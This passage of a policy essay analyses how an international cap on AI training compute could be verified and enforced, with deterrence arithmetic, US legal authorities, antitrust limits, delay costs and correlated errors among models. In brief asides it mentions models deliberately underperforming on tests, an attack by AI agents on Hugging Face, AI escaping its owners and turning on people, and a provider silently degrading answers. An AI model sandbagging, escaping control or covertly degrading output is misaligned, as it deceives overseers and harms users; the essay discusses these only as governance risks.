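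Plan A lists similar failures among the ways it could go wrong. Regulators might defer too much to companies, or leaders might underestimate a risk because they want their project to succeed. Its main remedy is to publish the evidence so that academics, competitors and courts can check an official's judgement. A company would also have a good reason to report a rival that broke the rules. Publication helps most when governments disagree with each other or care what the public thinks, and would help less if the American and Chinese governments both wanted to ignore the same violation.

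The proposal also relies on incentives, since each country would know that it could lose its computing power if it cheated. But other countries will act only if they are convinced that it cheated, and ambiguous evidence may not convince them.

A cap on training compute leaves inspectors less to interpret than a cap on capability or a ban on certain research. Inspectors from rival countries can count the same chips and usually agree on the total. They are more likely to disagree about whether a model did badly on a test on purpose, or whether a paper about user experience was really about making AI more capable. A cap on capability would better fit the goal of equal access, but it would also give biased officials more room to excuse a violation.

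## Enforcing the cap and keeping states inside it

Once inspectors find an illegal model, someone has to stop its owner from using it and deter others from building one. A government can fine a company, withdraw its licence or shut it down. No higher authority can do the same to a government that breaks the cap, so other states have to respond by withholding things it needs, damaging its assets or making threats.

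### When cheating stops paying

Suppose a company or a state is deciding whether to secretly train a model above the cap. It gains G if undetected and loses S if detected, and the chance of detection is p. The expected value of cheating is (1 − p)G − pS, which is negative when p exceeds G/(G + S).

| Situation | G | S | Chance of detection must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate gain, light penalty | 100 | 50 | 67% |
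| Moderate gain, heavy penalty | 100 | 300 | 25% |
| Lasting dominance, heavy penalty | 1,000 | 300 | 77% |

A heavy penalty can make up for weak inspection when the gain from cheating is moderate, but it helps much less when cheating could bring lasting dominance. If inspectors had only a 25% chance of catching a cheater in that case, the penalty needed to deter cheating would have to exceed 3,000, ten times the heavy penalty in the table.

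These figures hold only if a cheater gets nothing from the model once inspectors find it. By then, a state might already have designed weapons with it, or a company might have distilled it into a model that looks lawful. If a detected cheater keeps half the gain, p has to exceed G/(G/2 + S). With a gain of 100 and a penalty of 300, the required chance of detection rises only from 25% to 29%. With a gain of 1,000, it rises to 125%, so the penalty fails even if detection is certain. When the gain is that large, inspectors have to find the cheater before the model is useful.

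*AI breakout time* (2026) borrows an idea from the old nuclear deal with Iran, which aimed to keep the country at least a year away from having a bomb. An AI agreement could try to guarantee a minimum time between the start of a violation and its success. If one organisation held all the chips that Plan A would leave untracked, it could reach 10^24 FLOP in about two hours and 10^27 FLOP in about three months. No government could detect and stop a run in two hours. Three months might be enough for a police raid or sabotage, but probably not for trade sanctions to hurt.

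### Penalties for companies

A fine has to be very large to deter a frontier developer. If a secret model is worth $10 billion to a company and the chance of detection is 25%, the fine has to exceed $30 billion. A fine of $1 billion would work only if inspectors caught more than 91% of cheaters. A company also can't pay more than it owns, so one close to bankruptcy may take the risk. Prison sentences for managers who order illegal training would help, since managers can't pass a prison sentence on to shareholders.

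The AI Futures Project suggests that if the government is willing to impose harsh penalties on companies that break compute quotas, protecting and interviewing whistleblowers might be enough to verify compliance. That fits the formula, at least for companies where many employees would know about a violation.

Lawsuits by victims are a less reliable penalty. A reader of the AI Futures Project's post pointed out that Hugging Face, the main victim of the attack by OpenAI's agents, had since agreed to let Nvidia acquire it, which made a lawsuit unlikely. The reader preferred mandatory insurance, because developers would pay for the risk whether or not anyone sued.

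Withdrawing a licence is harsher than most fines, and a shutdown can happen quickly. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Anthropic took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline within hours of receiving a letter about them from the Commerce Department. A regulator could use the same kind of order against an illegal model, although it would also have to secure the weights and look for copies.

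A regulator may hesitate to shut down a company that millions of people depend on. A public advisor would make the threat of a shutdown more credible, because the company's customers could switch to a public service of the same quality. But if the same company also ran the public advisor, shutting it down would cut off the public service too. To avoid this, the state would need a second operator, or its own copy of the model's weights and enough chips to run the model.

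### What American law allows

The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could make companies slow down today with almost no preparation, though some of the government's options might need Congress. LawAI, a legal research institute, is more cautious. Its *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* states that a full system for tracking and licensing frontier models "would almost certainly require new legislation", though existing statutes might achieve parts of it. LawAI considers the Defense Production Act and export regulations among the most promising existing authorities.

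The Defense Production Act lets the government direct private industry for national defence. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use it to make Anthropic supply its technology on the Pentagon's terms, after the company refused to allow its use for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, argued that the legality of such an order depends on what the government demands. Enforcing a cap would use the same law for the opposite purpose, to restrict the AI that companies supply.

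One reader of the AI Futures Project's post doubted that courts would accept this, because Congress wrote the act to make factories produce more. The reader thought the president's emergency economic powers were no better, since the Supreme Court had ruled 6–3 that they did not authorise peacetime tariffs. No statute mentions training runs or capability caps. The reader estimated that a new law and the rules to implement it would take four to six years. Another reader replied that Congress had passed emergency laws within days of the September 11 attacks in 2001.

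In June, the Commerce Department used export controls on Anthropic by sending it an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on one company immediately and without public consultation. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this unprecedented for AI models. The requirement even covered Anthropic's foreign employees.

It isn't clear that the law allows this. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that people who prompt a model never see its weights or source code. The Commerce Department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules, and it wrote in 2016 that merely potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it. The letter also cited a rule on military intelligence in certain countries, but it applied to foreigners from every country. Commerce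 could answer that foreign laboratories can distil a model they can query. A company challenged the order in court on June 23, and Commerce ended the order a week later, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026).

Even if courts accepted this use of export controls, it would not limit how capable private AI could become. The controls restrict foreign access, so an American company could still train a stronger model and let its American staff use it.

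The order also shows how arbitrary penalties weaken deterrence. The government blamed a serious failure of Fable's safeguards, while Anthropic said the flaw was narrow and exposed only minor vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly planned no similar controls on models with comparable abilities. If a company that obeys the cap still has a 10% chance of suffering the full penalty, obeying becomes less attractive. With G = 100 and S = 300, the chance of detecting a real cheater has to exceed 32.5%, instead of 25%, to deter cheating. Published standards and a right of appeal would make a cap easier to enforce as well as fairer.

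A statute would also have to give inspectors a right of entry. METR's access to Anthropic's internal systems is voluntary, and readers of the AI Futures Project's post worried that a company could withdraw such access as soon as the findings threatened its training plans. Bank examiners have access by law and can arrive unannounced. The bills now before Congress could provide some of these powers.

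### Whether companies may agree on a cap themselves

Without a statute, developers could try to limit themselves by agreement, but American antitrust law restricts what competitors may agree on. On September 18, 2026, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) describes their argument that the companies made an illegal deal to slow down, largely on September 12, when Amodei published his first essay on pacing and the leaders of the other three companies publicly agreed with it. The subscribers argue that slower progress makes their subscriptions less valuable.

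Public statements of support are much weaker evidence of a deal than a signed contract. But a real agreement to cap capability would be easier to challenge, since its whole purpose would be to stop the companies from outdoing each other. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety conversations, while Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for one.

Gold (2026) reported that senators had tried to add an AI antitrust exemption to a defense bill (*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). The Trump administration was hostile to the idea and called it "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both safety rules and an exemption (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*).

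Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, but many wanted official guidance on which kinds of cooperation are legal. One warned that industries have long used safety as an excuse for standards that harm competition. Another, citing a Supreme Court case about professional engineers, doubted that agencies are allowed to weigh safety benefits against lost competition. A third thought regulating AI directly was the best policy.

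Direct regulation would avoid most of the problem, because companies that obey a cap written by Congress are following the law rather than making a deal with each other. Even the subscribers who sued don't object to companies asking Congress for rules.

### Penalties for states

If a state breaks the cap, other countries can start by cutting off its access to shared AI services and new chips. They can then add wider trade sanctions, sabotage its data centres and, as a last resort, use military force. The early steps are safer but slow, and states have a poor record of punishing each other. North Korea, for example, left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions.

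Most countries can't make advanced chips, so a refusal to sell them any would be a serious threat. The threat is weaker against China because the United States already restricts sales there, and a penalty already in force can't deter a new violation. In November 2026, Washington tightened the restrictions with a rule requiring licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The US could still offer to relax these controls in return for compliance, which would give China something to lose if it later stopped complying.

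Anthropic argued in its May paper that tighter controls could give the US a lead of 12 to 24 months and that safety talks with China are most promising when the US is far ahead. The paper cites an analysis in which Huawei makes 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. A large lead would give China more reason to accept a cap and the US more reason to refuse one.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose that states deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them, a strategy they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. The strategy needs no treaty, and the threat is believable because a rival facing permanent domination has little to lose, but it is much less believable against a small violation. Few governments would risk a war over another country's model scoring 5 points above a shared limit, so a state could exceed the cap in small steps.

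The penalties needed depend on how much leaders think they can gain by cheating. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI will not end the mutual vulnerability of nuclear powers. If he is right, even a successful cheater could not safely dominate a nuclear rival, and G may be closer to 100 than to 1,000. But some leaders may still expect dominance and act on that expectation. In the same collection, Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger comes from the long period of uncertainty before AGI, when states can easily misjudge each other. A cap could prolong that period.

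Fear of losing control of AI would also reduce G. Suppose a state expects to gain 1,000 from a model it can control and to lose 5,000 from one that escapes, and puts the chance of escape at 10%. The expected gain is 900 − 500 = 400, and with a penalty of 300, the chance of detection needed to deter the state falls from 77% to 57%. At a 17% chance of escape, the expected gain is about zero. But this fear would do little to stop a state from going slightly above a cap that everyone considers safe.

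### Whether universal access keeps states inside

A public AI advisor available worldwide could make countries more willing to accept a cap. A country that has an excellent advisor for its doctors and schools doesn't need its own frontier model for those purposes. Members would also lose a valuable service if they had to leave the agreement.

For example, suppose a secret national model would be worth 100, with 60 from ordinary uses such as medicine and 40 from being ahead of other countries, and that the existing penalty for cheating is 50. Shared access provides the 60 lawfully, which reduces the gain from cheating to 40. If cheaters also lose shared access, the penalty rises by 60 to 110.

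| Arrangement | G | S | Chance of detection must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shared access | 100 | 50 | 67% |
| Access that nobody can lose | 40 | 50 | 44% |
| Access that cheaters lose | 40 | 110 | 27% |
| Access that cheaters lose, but cheating brings dominance | 1,000 | 110 | 90% |

In this example, shared access helps even if it is unconditional, because it removes the ordinary reasons for building a model. Making access conditional on compliance helps more, but then it isn't universal. Cutting off a country would punish tenants and patients who had no part in the violation, while the officials responsible would probably keep the secret model. Losing the public advisor also matters least to a country that has cheated successfully, because it then has a better model.

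The two aims are partly compatible if the penalty is a loss of other benefits. Intelsat for AGI, for example, would give countries in good standing a share of the profits as well as cheap access. A global agreement could withhold profits, votes and new chips from a government that cheated while still letting its residents use the public advisor. It could also stop sending that country upgrades, leaving residents with an older version. These penalties would be lighter than complete exclusion.

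The main danger, shown in the last row of the table, is that when everyone has equally good AI, a small improvement puts its owner ahead of the whole world, and a cap prevents law-abiding rivals from responding. Without a cap, the same improvement might only help a country catch up, and others would soon overtake it. Universal access therefore weakens the motive to build AI for ordinary benefits, but the cap that comes with it can strengthen the motive to build AI for power. This matters a great deal for the US and China, but little for the many countries that could not train a frontier model anyway.

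### Threatening to destroy compute

Plan A tries to hold the United States and China to the agreement by putting their AI chips at risk. The AI Futures Project worries that a long slowdown would leave huge numbers of chips available for a sudden burst of AI development if the agreement collapsed. Its solution is "mutually assured compute destruction". According to Buteau's *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*, the countries would place or build large data centres so that if one country left the agreement, the other could disable or destroy its chips before it gained a decisive advantage. Some Chinese data centres would be in Canada and some American ones in Mongolia.

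This would be a good defence against a state that openly abandons the agreement and tries to use its declared chips. It would be much less useful against a secret programme. If the two sides destroyed every chip they had tracked, only the untracked ones would be left, and whoever had hidden the most would suddenly lead the world.

The threat also has to be believable. A country that destroys its rival's chips can expect to lose its own, so it may tolerate a violation. If the chance that it responds is q, the expected penalty for a detected cheater is qS. With G = 100 and S = 300, deterrence requires a 25% chance of detection if the response is certain, but 50% if there is only a one-in-three chance of a response. A universal advisor would make the problem worse, because destroying the chips would also take away the medical and legal advice that everyone depends on.

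Friedman argues that vulnerable data centres could make the two countries less secure. Nuclear powers hide some of their missiles so that they can still retaliate after an attack. Data centres can't be hidden, so a government that expected to lose its own might seize or destroy the other side's first, perhaps because of a false alarm.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the plan, adds that radar can show both sides whether anyone has launched nuclear missiles, but no instrument can show that AI development has become dangerous. Governments would have to rely on experts who often disagree. China and the United States may also depend on AI to different degrees. If China's economy needed fewer chips, China might gain an advantage by triggering the destruction of both countries' chips.

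The critique's main complaint is that Plan A has no procedure for settling disputes before they reach that point. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that keeps learning while in use. American regulators want to ban it and Chinese regulators don't. The two presidents threaten and shout at each other until Xi agrees to a ban that applies to both countries. The critic doubts that either government would put much of its economy at risk without knowing how it would settle such arguments. A Plan A co-author replied that research transparency and mutual vulnerability would still be better than the present, and that the project would gladly adopt a better procedure if someone proposed one.

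A better system would have smaller, reversible penalties. Governments could, for example, first switch off a tenth of a violator's declared chips for a month, then more if the violation continued. A panel could decide within a few days whether the evidence justified the first step, though the US and China would still have to agree on its members.

The multi-sovereign deterrence proposal offers a more graduated response. An international organisation would hold most frontier compute in a few secure places and could refuse access to a state that broke the rules. Members would also have shared off-switches and, in extreme cases, could act alone. Spreading the power to respond makes a response more likely. If each of nine members independently had a 10% chance of acting against a violation, the chance that at least one would act would be 1 − 0.9^9, or about 61%.

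The same arithmetic applies to mistakes. If each of nine members had a 1% chance per year of wrongly shutting everything down, mistaken shutdowns would happen in about 9% of years, compared with 2% for two members. Requiring three members to agree would prevent most such mistakes but would make it easier for a powerful cheater to bribe or frighten the others into doing nothing. Like Plan A's threat, the system would work only on compute that its members could find.

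### The diplomatic position in December 2026

The United States and China have not agreed to anything like a shared cap. In September 2026 their presidents agreed to set up a channel for AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). A channel can help governments discuss a suspicious data centre before they react to it, but it gives them no limit to enforce.

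Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that they disagreed about international rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That would restrict how a country's military uses AI, but not how capable its models can be. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected the new American chip restrictions to test the improved relationship.

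China may also feel little need for a cap. According to the critic of Plan A, China is a rising country only about eight months behind the US in AI, and ahead in batteries, industrial robots and electricity production. The critic doubts it would accept such intrusive inspections to avoid falling further behind. The plan's author conceded that this would weaken China's motive, but thought the US would then have more reason to want an agreement.

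On November 23, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). Independent oversight could make violations more likely to be detected. Punishing a major violator through the UN would be much harder, because the US and China can each veto Security Council sanctions.

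IFP recommends that the US and China use their talks for a more modest purpose, writing joint guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI capability and preparing ways to verify compliance, without yet agreeing on a limit. This preparation would matter if a crisis suddenly made them want a limit. Without that preparation, the AI Futures Project warns, each country might have to shut down most of its AI chips to convince the other that it had stopped, and a public advisor would have to run on the remaining chips.

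## What a cap costs in innovation, competition and error

Even if everyone obeyed a cap, people would wait longer for better medicines and faster growth, developers would have less reason to invest, and anyone who relied on the public advisor would share its mistakes. Exemptions could reduce some of these losses for vetted users, such as network defenders, but not for everyone else.

### The break-even on delay

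Suppose AI above the cap would bring benefits worth B a year, the cap delays them by D years, and the future the cap protects is worth V. The delay forgoes benefits worth D × B. If the cap lowers the chance of losing that future by r, the expected gain is r × V, so the cap is worthwhile when r exceeds DB/V. With a two-year delay and a future worth 100 years of those benefits, r has to exceed two percentage points. If the chance of losing that future were 10% without the cap, the cap would have to bring it below 8%.

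| Delay | Value of the future, in years of benefits | Cut in risk needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 20 | 10 points |
| 2 years | 100 | 2 points |
| 2 years | 10,000 | 0.02 points |
| 10 years | 100 | 10 points |
| 10 years | 10,000 | 0.1 points |

D is how long the cap delays the benefits, which may differ from how long the cap lasts. A cap that halves the speed of progress for two years delays the benefits by one year, while a permanent cap adds another year of losses every year. Some research bans are temporary, like the 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA, but bans on human cloning may never end.

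*AI 2040* would delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, so if V is 100B, it has to cut the risk by ten percentage points to justify the delay. According to Rodriguez and Cox, its co-author Daniel Kokotajlo thinks AI would more likely than not turn on people under current conditions, and puts the chance of total catastrophe under the plan at roughly 15%. On those estimates, the plan cuts the risk by more than 35 points, well above the ten required. Someone who puts the initial risk at only 5% should reject the plan, because removing that risk completely would save just five points.

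### How the estimates change the answer

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) makes the strongest case against a long wait. About 170,000 people die every day, or 124 million in two years, and superintelligence might prevent many of these deaths by curing disease and ageing. In Bostrom's simplest model, people have 40 years left on average and would have 1,400 if superintelligence were launched successfully. Launching gives people more expected years of life than never launching if (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, where x is the chance that it kills everyone. This holds for any x below about 97%.

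A temporary cap is much easier to justify than a permanent one because it only postpones the launch. Suppose one person in 40 dies each year and an immediate launch has a 20% chance of killing everyone. About 5% of people now alive would die during a two-year delay, so the delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk from 20% to about 16%.

In Bostrom's more detailed models, the best delay is usually months or a few years. It is longer for people who dislike gambling with their lives. Discounting the distant future also usually favours waiting, because centuries of extra life then count for less, though it can favour hurrying if life after superintelligence would be much better than life now. People gain little by waiting if safety research is very slow, and don't need to wait long if it is very fast. Bostrom often favours moving quickly to AGI and pausing briefly before full deployment,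 since researchers can learn most from the actual system. A cap that forbade building that system would prevent this research.

These calculations count only people alive today. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that they ignore future generations, people's actual preferences and their consent. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse for the prospect of living to 1,000, and wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds superintelligence. If counting future generations makes V worth 10,000 years of benefits, a two-year delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by more than 0.02 percentage points.

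People also disagree about B. Bayesian Investor's *Financial Costs of an AI Pause* (2026) models a two-year international pause from 2028 that slows AI progress fivefold. In the median case, the S&P 500 index of US shares immediately falls 27.8%, and the lost AI revenue has a present value of about $112 trillion. AI revenue in 2040 is $26 trillion with the pause and $201 trillion without it. If the pause only delayed progress by two years, 2040 revenue would equal the 2038 level of $101 trillion, so more than two-fifths of the gap comes from the model's other assumptions, mainly that regulation halves the speed of progress after the pause. The length of the pause affects share prices much less, with a fall of 27.5% for a one-year pause and 29.6% for a four-year one.

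B should also exclude anything people would get from lawful AI, which would keep spreading under a cap. Kokotajlo thinks AI frozen at today's level would still, over 20 years, change the world as much as the internet did. If lawful AI would bring 40% of the benefits, the cut in risk needed in the first example falls from 2 points to 1.2. A free public advisor might increase that share by giving AI to people who wouldn't otherwise use it.

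The benefits that only more capable AI can bring may grow over time. The essay *AI risks are not fundamentally unique* compares pausing AI now to pausing electricity in 1880, because AI may eventually drive nearly all economic growth. One reader replied that growth would comfortably exceed 5% a year even if AI's basic intelligence stayed at its 2027 level, as companies adapted it to robots. The essay's author was very sceptical, partly because limits on AI chips would also slow the training of robots. A global cap would make this disagreement hard to settle. A reader of Overcoming Bias pointed out that no country would be outside a global pause to show the others what they were missing.

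Estimates of r vary most. In the model from *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a two-year pause by both sides cuts the chance of catastrophe from 80% to 6.7%, or from 87% to 26.1% if AI takes off more slowly. Either cut is at least thirty times the two-point break-even, but the levels of danger are assumptions, so anyone who rejects them has no reason to accept the result.

A cap can also increase risk. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) separates the danger of developing AI further from the danger of the models that already exist. A month's pause is worthwhile only if the research done in that month removes more future danger than the existing models create in the meantime. Developers may also have more compute when the pause ends and use it to advance faster. If the cap raises the overall risk, r is negative and no value of V can justify the cap.

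Raising the cap as evidence of safety arrives would reduce the losses from delay. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, model a regulator and a firm that both learn about a technology by scaling it up and by waiting. The firm may know more than the regulator, but it doesn't bear all the harm it could cause. They prove that a limit that moves with the evidence gives the best worst-case result, whatever the firm knows and however much it favours risk. The regulator also never has a reason to abandon the policy later. The model has only one firm and a regulator that acts for society, so it leaves out foreign rivals and political pressure. Still, it supports reviewing a cap regularly rather than fixing it for years.

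### What private rivals contribute

Competing companies cut prices to win customers, try methods that a single developer might dismiss, and have good reason to expose each other's faults. Konwinski sums up the safety case for openness as "Safety is error correction." He argues that medicine, aviation and engineering progressed because talented people could openly challenge assumptions and find mistakes. He makes a similar point about the internet, where researchers and entrepreneurs could build on open protocols without asking permission.

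Older legal monopolies give mixed evidence. Bell Labs, the research arm of the US telephone monopoly AT&T, invented the transistor in 1947, so a protected company can do outstanding research if its income is secure. But AT&T stopped customers from attaching other companies' equipment to its network until regulators ended the ban in 1968. Intelsat, the satellite monopoly, cut its prices in rich countries once it faced competition. Neither monopoly is a close parallel to a legal cap on quality, because both could improve their own services as much as they liked.

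Defenders of a cap can accept most of this and still argue that rivalry is dangerous above a certain level. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) recall in *Racing to Ruin* that Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, was asked in January whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor joined in, and he said he thought so. Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world but said an agreement would be very hard to enforce.

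In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms develop a technology that could destroy the whole industry. Each continues as long as the percentage gain in profit exceeds the added chance of disaster, so a firm would work another month to raise profits by 3% at a 2% chance of disaster. Fudenberg and Koh also assume that a stronger rival never reduces the percentage gain from advancing, and as a result competing firms always push the technology at least as far as a monopolist would. If each firm learns too slowly that the other has stopped, both may continue until disaster occurs. A cap with quick inspections could prevent that. But the model leaves out the benefit of competition that Konwinski cares about most, that rivals find each other's mistakes, because the danger in it depends only on how advanced the technology is.

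A cap could even increase competition below the limit. Kokotajlo wants to slow the leaders and publish their research so that companies in many countries can catch up. AI would then become a commodity, with many equivalent products competing for customers under transparency rules like those that require ingredient lists on food. This requires a law that lets private developers match the public advisor. If the law reserved that level for one public body, people would lose the benefits of competition without being any safer from a race between developers, because the cap would already have stopped it.

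### Paying for progress without a lead

Companies spend billions on training because a better model attracts customers. Much of that incentive disappears if a free public advisor is as good as anything a company is allowed to sell. Suppose a better model would cost $2 billion to train and earn $3 billion. A company would normally train it for the $1 billion profit, but it won't if a cap bars it from selling the model. The public advisor may then stop improving too, unless the state pays for the research that companies used to do.

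Contracts are the most direct substitute. The state could pay several developers to build candidates for the next public model and choose the best, but the developers would need an exemption to train and test above the current cap. Forethought's international project would also hire companies to do its development, though Forethought lists reduced innovation as a possible downside of centralising the work and worries that bureaucracy could make the project incompetent or slow. Contracts guarantee that developers get paid even if their ideas fail, but officials have to decide in advance which ideas to fund.

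A prize avoids that decision, but it can be expensive. Abecassis and colleagues projected that a leading training run would cost $6.6 billion by 2028. If four equally matched companies each spent that much and only the winner got paid, the prize would have to exceed $26.4 billion for any of them to expect a profit. Prizes work better for cheaper goals. IFP, for example, recommends philanthropically funded competitions for verification technology, which a cap would need anyway.

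Companies could also compete to provide the same capability for less money. Suppose the public advisor answers a billion questions a day at one cent each, which costs $3.65 billion a year. A company that halved the cost would save the state about $1.8 billion a year. If its contract let it keep half the saving, it would receive about $900 million a year, and the state could use the rest to give people more inference.

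Rewarding efficiency works poorly with a cap on training compute, because some methods that reduce the compute needed to run a model also reduce the compute needed to train it. The reward would then help developers build more capable models within the same limit. A cap on measured capability would avoid this problem.

Companies could also compete by specialising. A company could adapt a model to a rare disease, a language with few speakers or the building codes of one city, and sell it to people the general advisor serves badly. The law could keep advice equal by requiring the maker of a model specialised in evictions to offer it to landlords and tenants at the same price.

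### When everyone makes the same mistake

If a million patients ask about the same medicine and each advisor has a 1% chance of being wrong about it, an average of 10,000 patients will get bad advice, however many advisors there are. But if all the patients use one advisor that always gives the same answer, there is a 1% chance that all of them get bad advice. If they are split evenly among a hundred independent advisors, a mistake would usually affect only a few per cent of them, and their doctors might notice that the advice differed.

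AI models may also narrow the range of ideas people consider. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 70 models on 100 open-ended requests and reported detailed results for 25 of the models. The study measured similarity by converting each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and comparing the lists. Answers from different models were 71% to 82% similar on average. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river.

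Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues showed in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) that some of this similarity comes from answering the same question. Among pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, 20% to 32% still had similarity scores above 0.8, a level the earlier study had treated as evidence of convergence. The original pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the effect remained. Of 750 new metaphors about time from 15 models, 80.5% mentioned a river, but the rest used many different images, and changing the prompt reliably made the answers more varied.

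Neither study compared the models with people. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) cites a study by Wenger and Kenett that did, which found that models' answers to creative tasks were much more alike than people's. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) cites research in which ChatGPT made individual stories more creative but the stories as a group less diverse. A public advisor could reduce this effect by offering several options whenever a question has no single right answer. That would help someone choosing a career or writing a speech, but not someone who needs the safe dose of a drug.

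### Several models at the same level

A government could license several developers to offer models at the cap, so people could get a second opinion. This is sensible, but it helps only if the models make different mistakes.

Kim and colleagues tested this on two large collections of multiple-choice results. In one, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third by random choice. In the other, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, such pairs agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by random choice. Random choice is a weak comparison, since some wrong answers are tempting to anyone. More worryingly for a capped market, the more accurate two models were, the more often their mistakes matched, even when the models came from different companies.

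Someone who trusted two models from the first collection whenever they agreed would get no warning in 60% of the cases where both were wrong. Kim and colleagues found the same weakness when one model graded others. It marked a wrong answer as right if it had made the same mistake, and it couldn't give credit for a right answer to a question it had got wrong itself. Models at the cap would therefore be poor judges of each other, and nobody outside the exempt institutions would have a better judge.

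Shared mistakes can also shut people out. Kim and colleagues simulated up to 20 employers, each using a randomly chosen model to pick the top quarter of applicants for the same job. With 20 employers, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the employers had chosen independently at random, the figure would have been 0.75^20, or 0.3%. Part of the difference is legitimate because some applicants were unsuitable.

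*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) measured how much a second or third opinion might add by having GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro estimate the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, while Spiro puts the usual figure for human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3. If every model's error has the same variance and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, averaging n models' estimates leaves a share ρ + (1 − ρ)/n of that variance.

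| Correlation between errors | Error variance left after averaging three forecasters |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 33% |
| 0.2 (typical people) | 47% |
| 0.77 (the three models) | 85% |

On these figures, even a thousand models would leave 77% of the variance. But the measure probably exaggerates how alike the models are. Spiro subtracts the same outcome from every forecast, so an event that surprised everyone counts as a shared error even if the models reasoned differently. The models are also old, and the human figure comes from earlier research, not from people answering the same 568 questions.

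Spiro found no sign that the models' biases had spread to people on Metaculus, the forecasting site the questions came from. But these forecasters were much more accurate than the models, and the test would probably have missed a small effect. People who know little about a subject are more likely to accept an advisor's answer.

All these studies looked at models from a market without a cap, so competition alone doesn't produce independent advice. Licensing several models would still protect people from faults that only one of them has. The state could increase this protection by paying for models trained on different data or with different methods, and by measuring how often they share mistakes. It could also let examiners use the next, more capable model to check the public ones and publish corrections. The advisors would then have a better system checking them again, without anyone getting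 better private advice.

### Who controls the answers

A government that runs the only lawful source of the best advice can influence what people believe. It could tell the advisor to emphasise arguments for its side of a ballot measure, or to omit a scandal. One changed instruction would affect every user, and few would notice. Anthropic's abandoned policy of silently degrading some answers shows that private providers can also change answers covertly, but their customers can move to a competitor.

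The voting rules in Forethought's plan would stop any one government from changing the model's basic instructions, but they would not stop several governments with a shared interest, such as hiding evidence about a joint military operation.

A government could also learn what its opponents ask their AI advisors. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticizes Plan A for guaranteeing unrecorded conversations on at most 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide, and for having no means of making governments keep even that promise. The plan's author replied that the plan could work with much more private use, and that other likely futures offer less protection. A reader argued that any plan that avoids concentrating power has a nearly identical version that concentrates it, and that the governments and companies in charge would rationally choose that version.

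Requiring the public advisor to publish its instructions and every change to them would make interference easier to detect. An independent agency with secure funding could run the advisor, and courts could hear complaints. Outside researchers could regularly ask the advisor politically sensitive questions and compare its answers over time.

Licensing several operators to run the same model would help against political pressure, because a government would have to influence all of them. But the operators would still share any mistake or bias in the model's weights. Separately trained models would give some protection against both, but would cost much more. Either way, the government would have to be barred from withdrawing an operator's licence because it disliked the answers.
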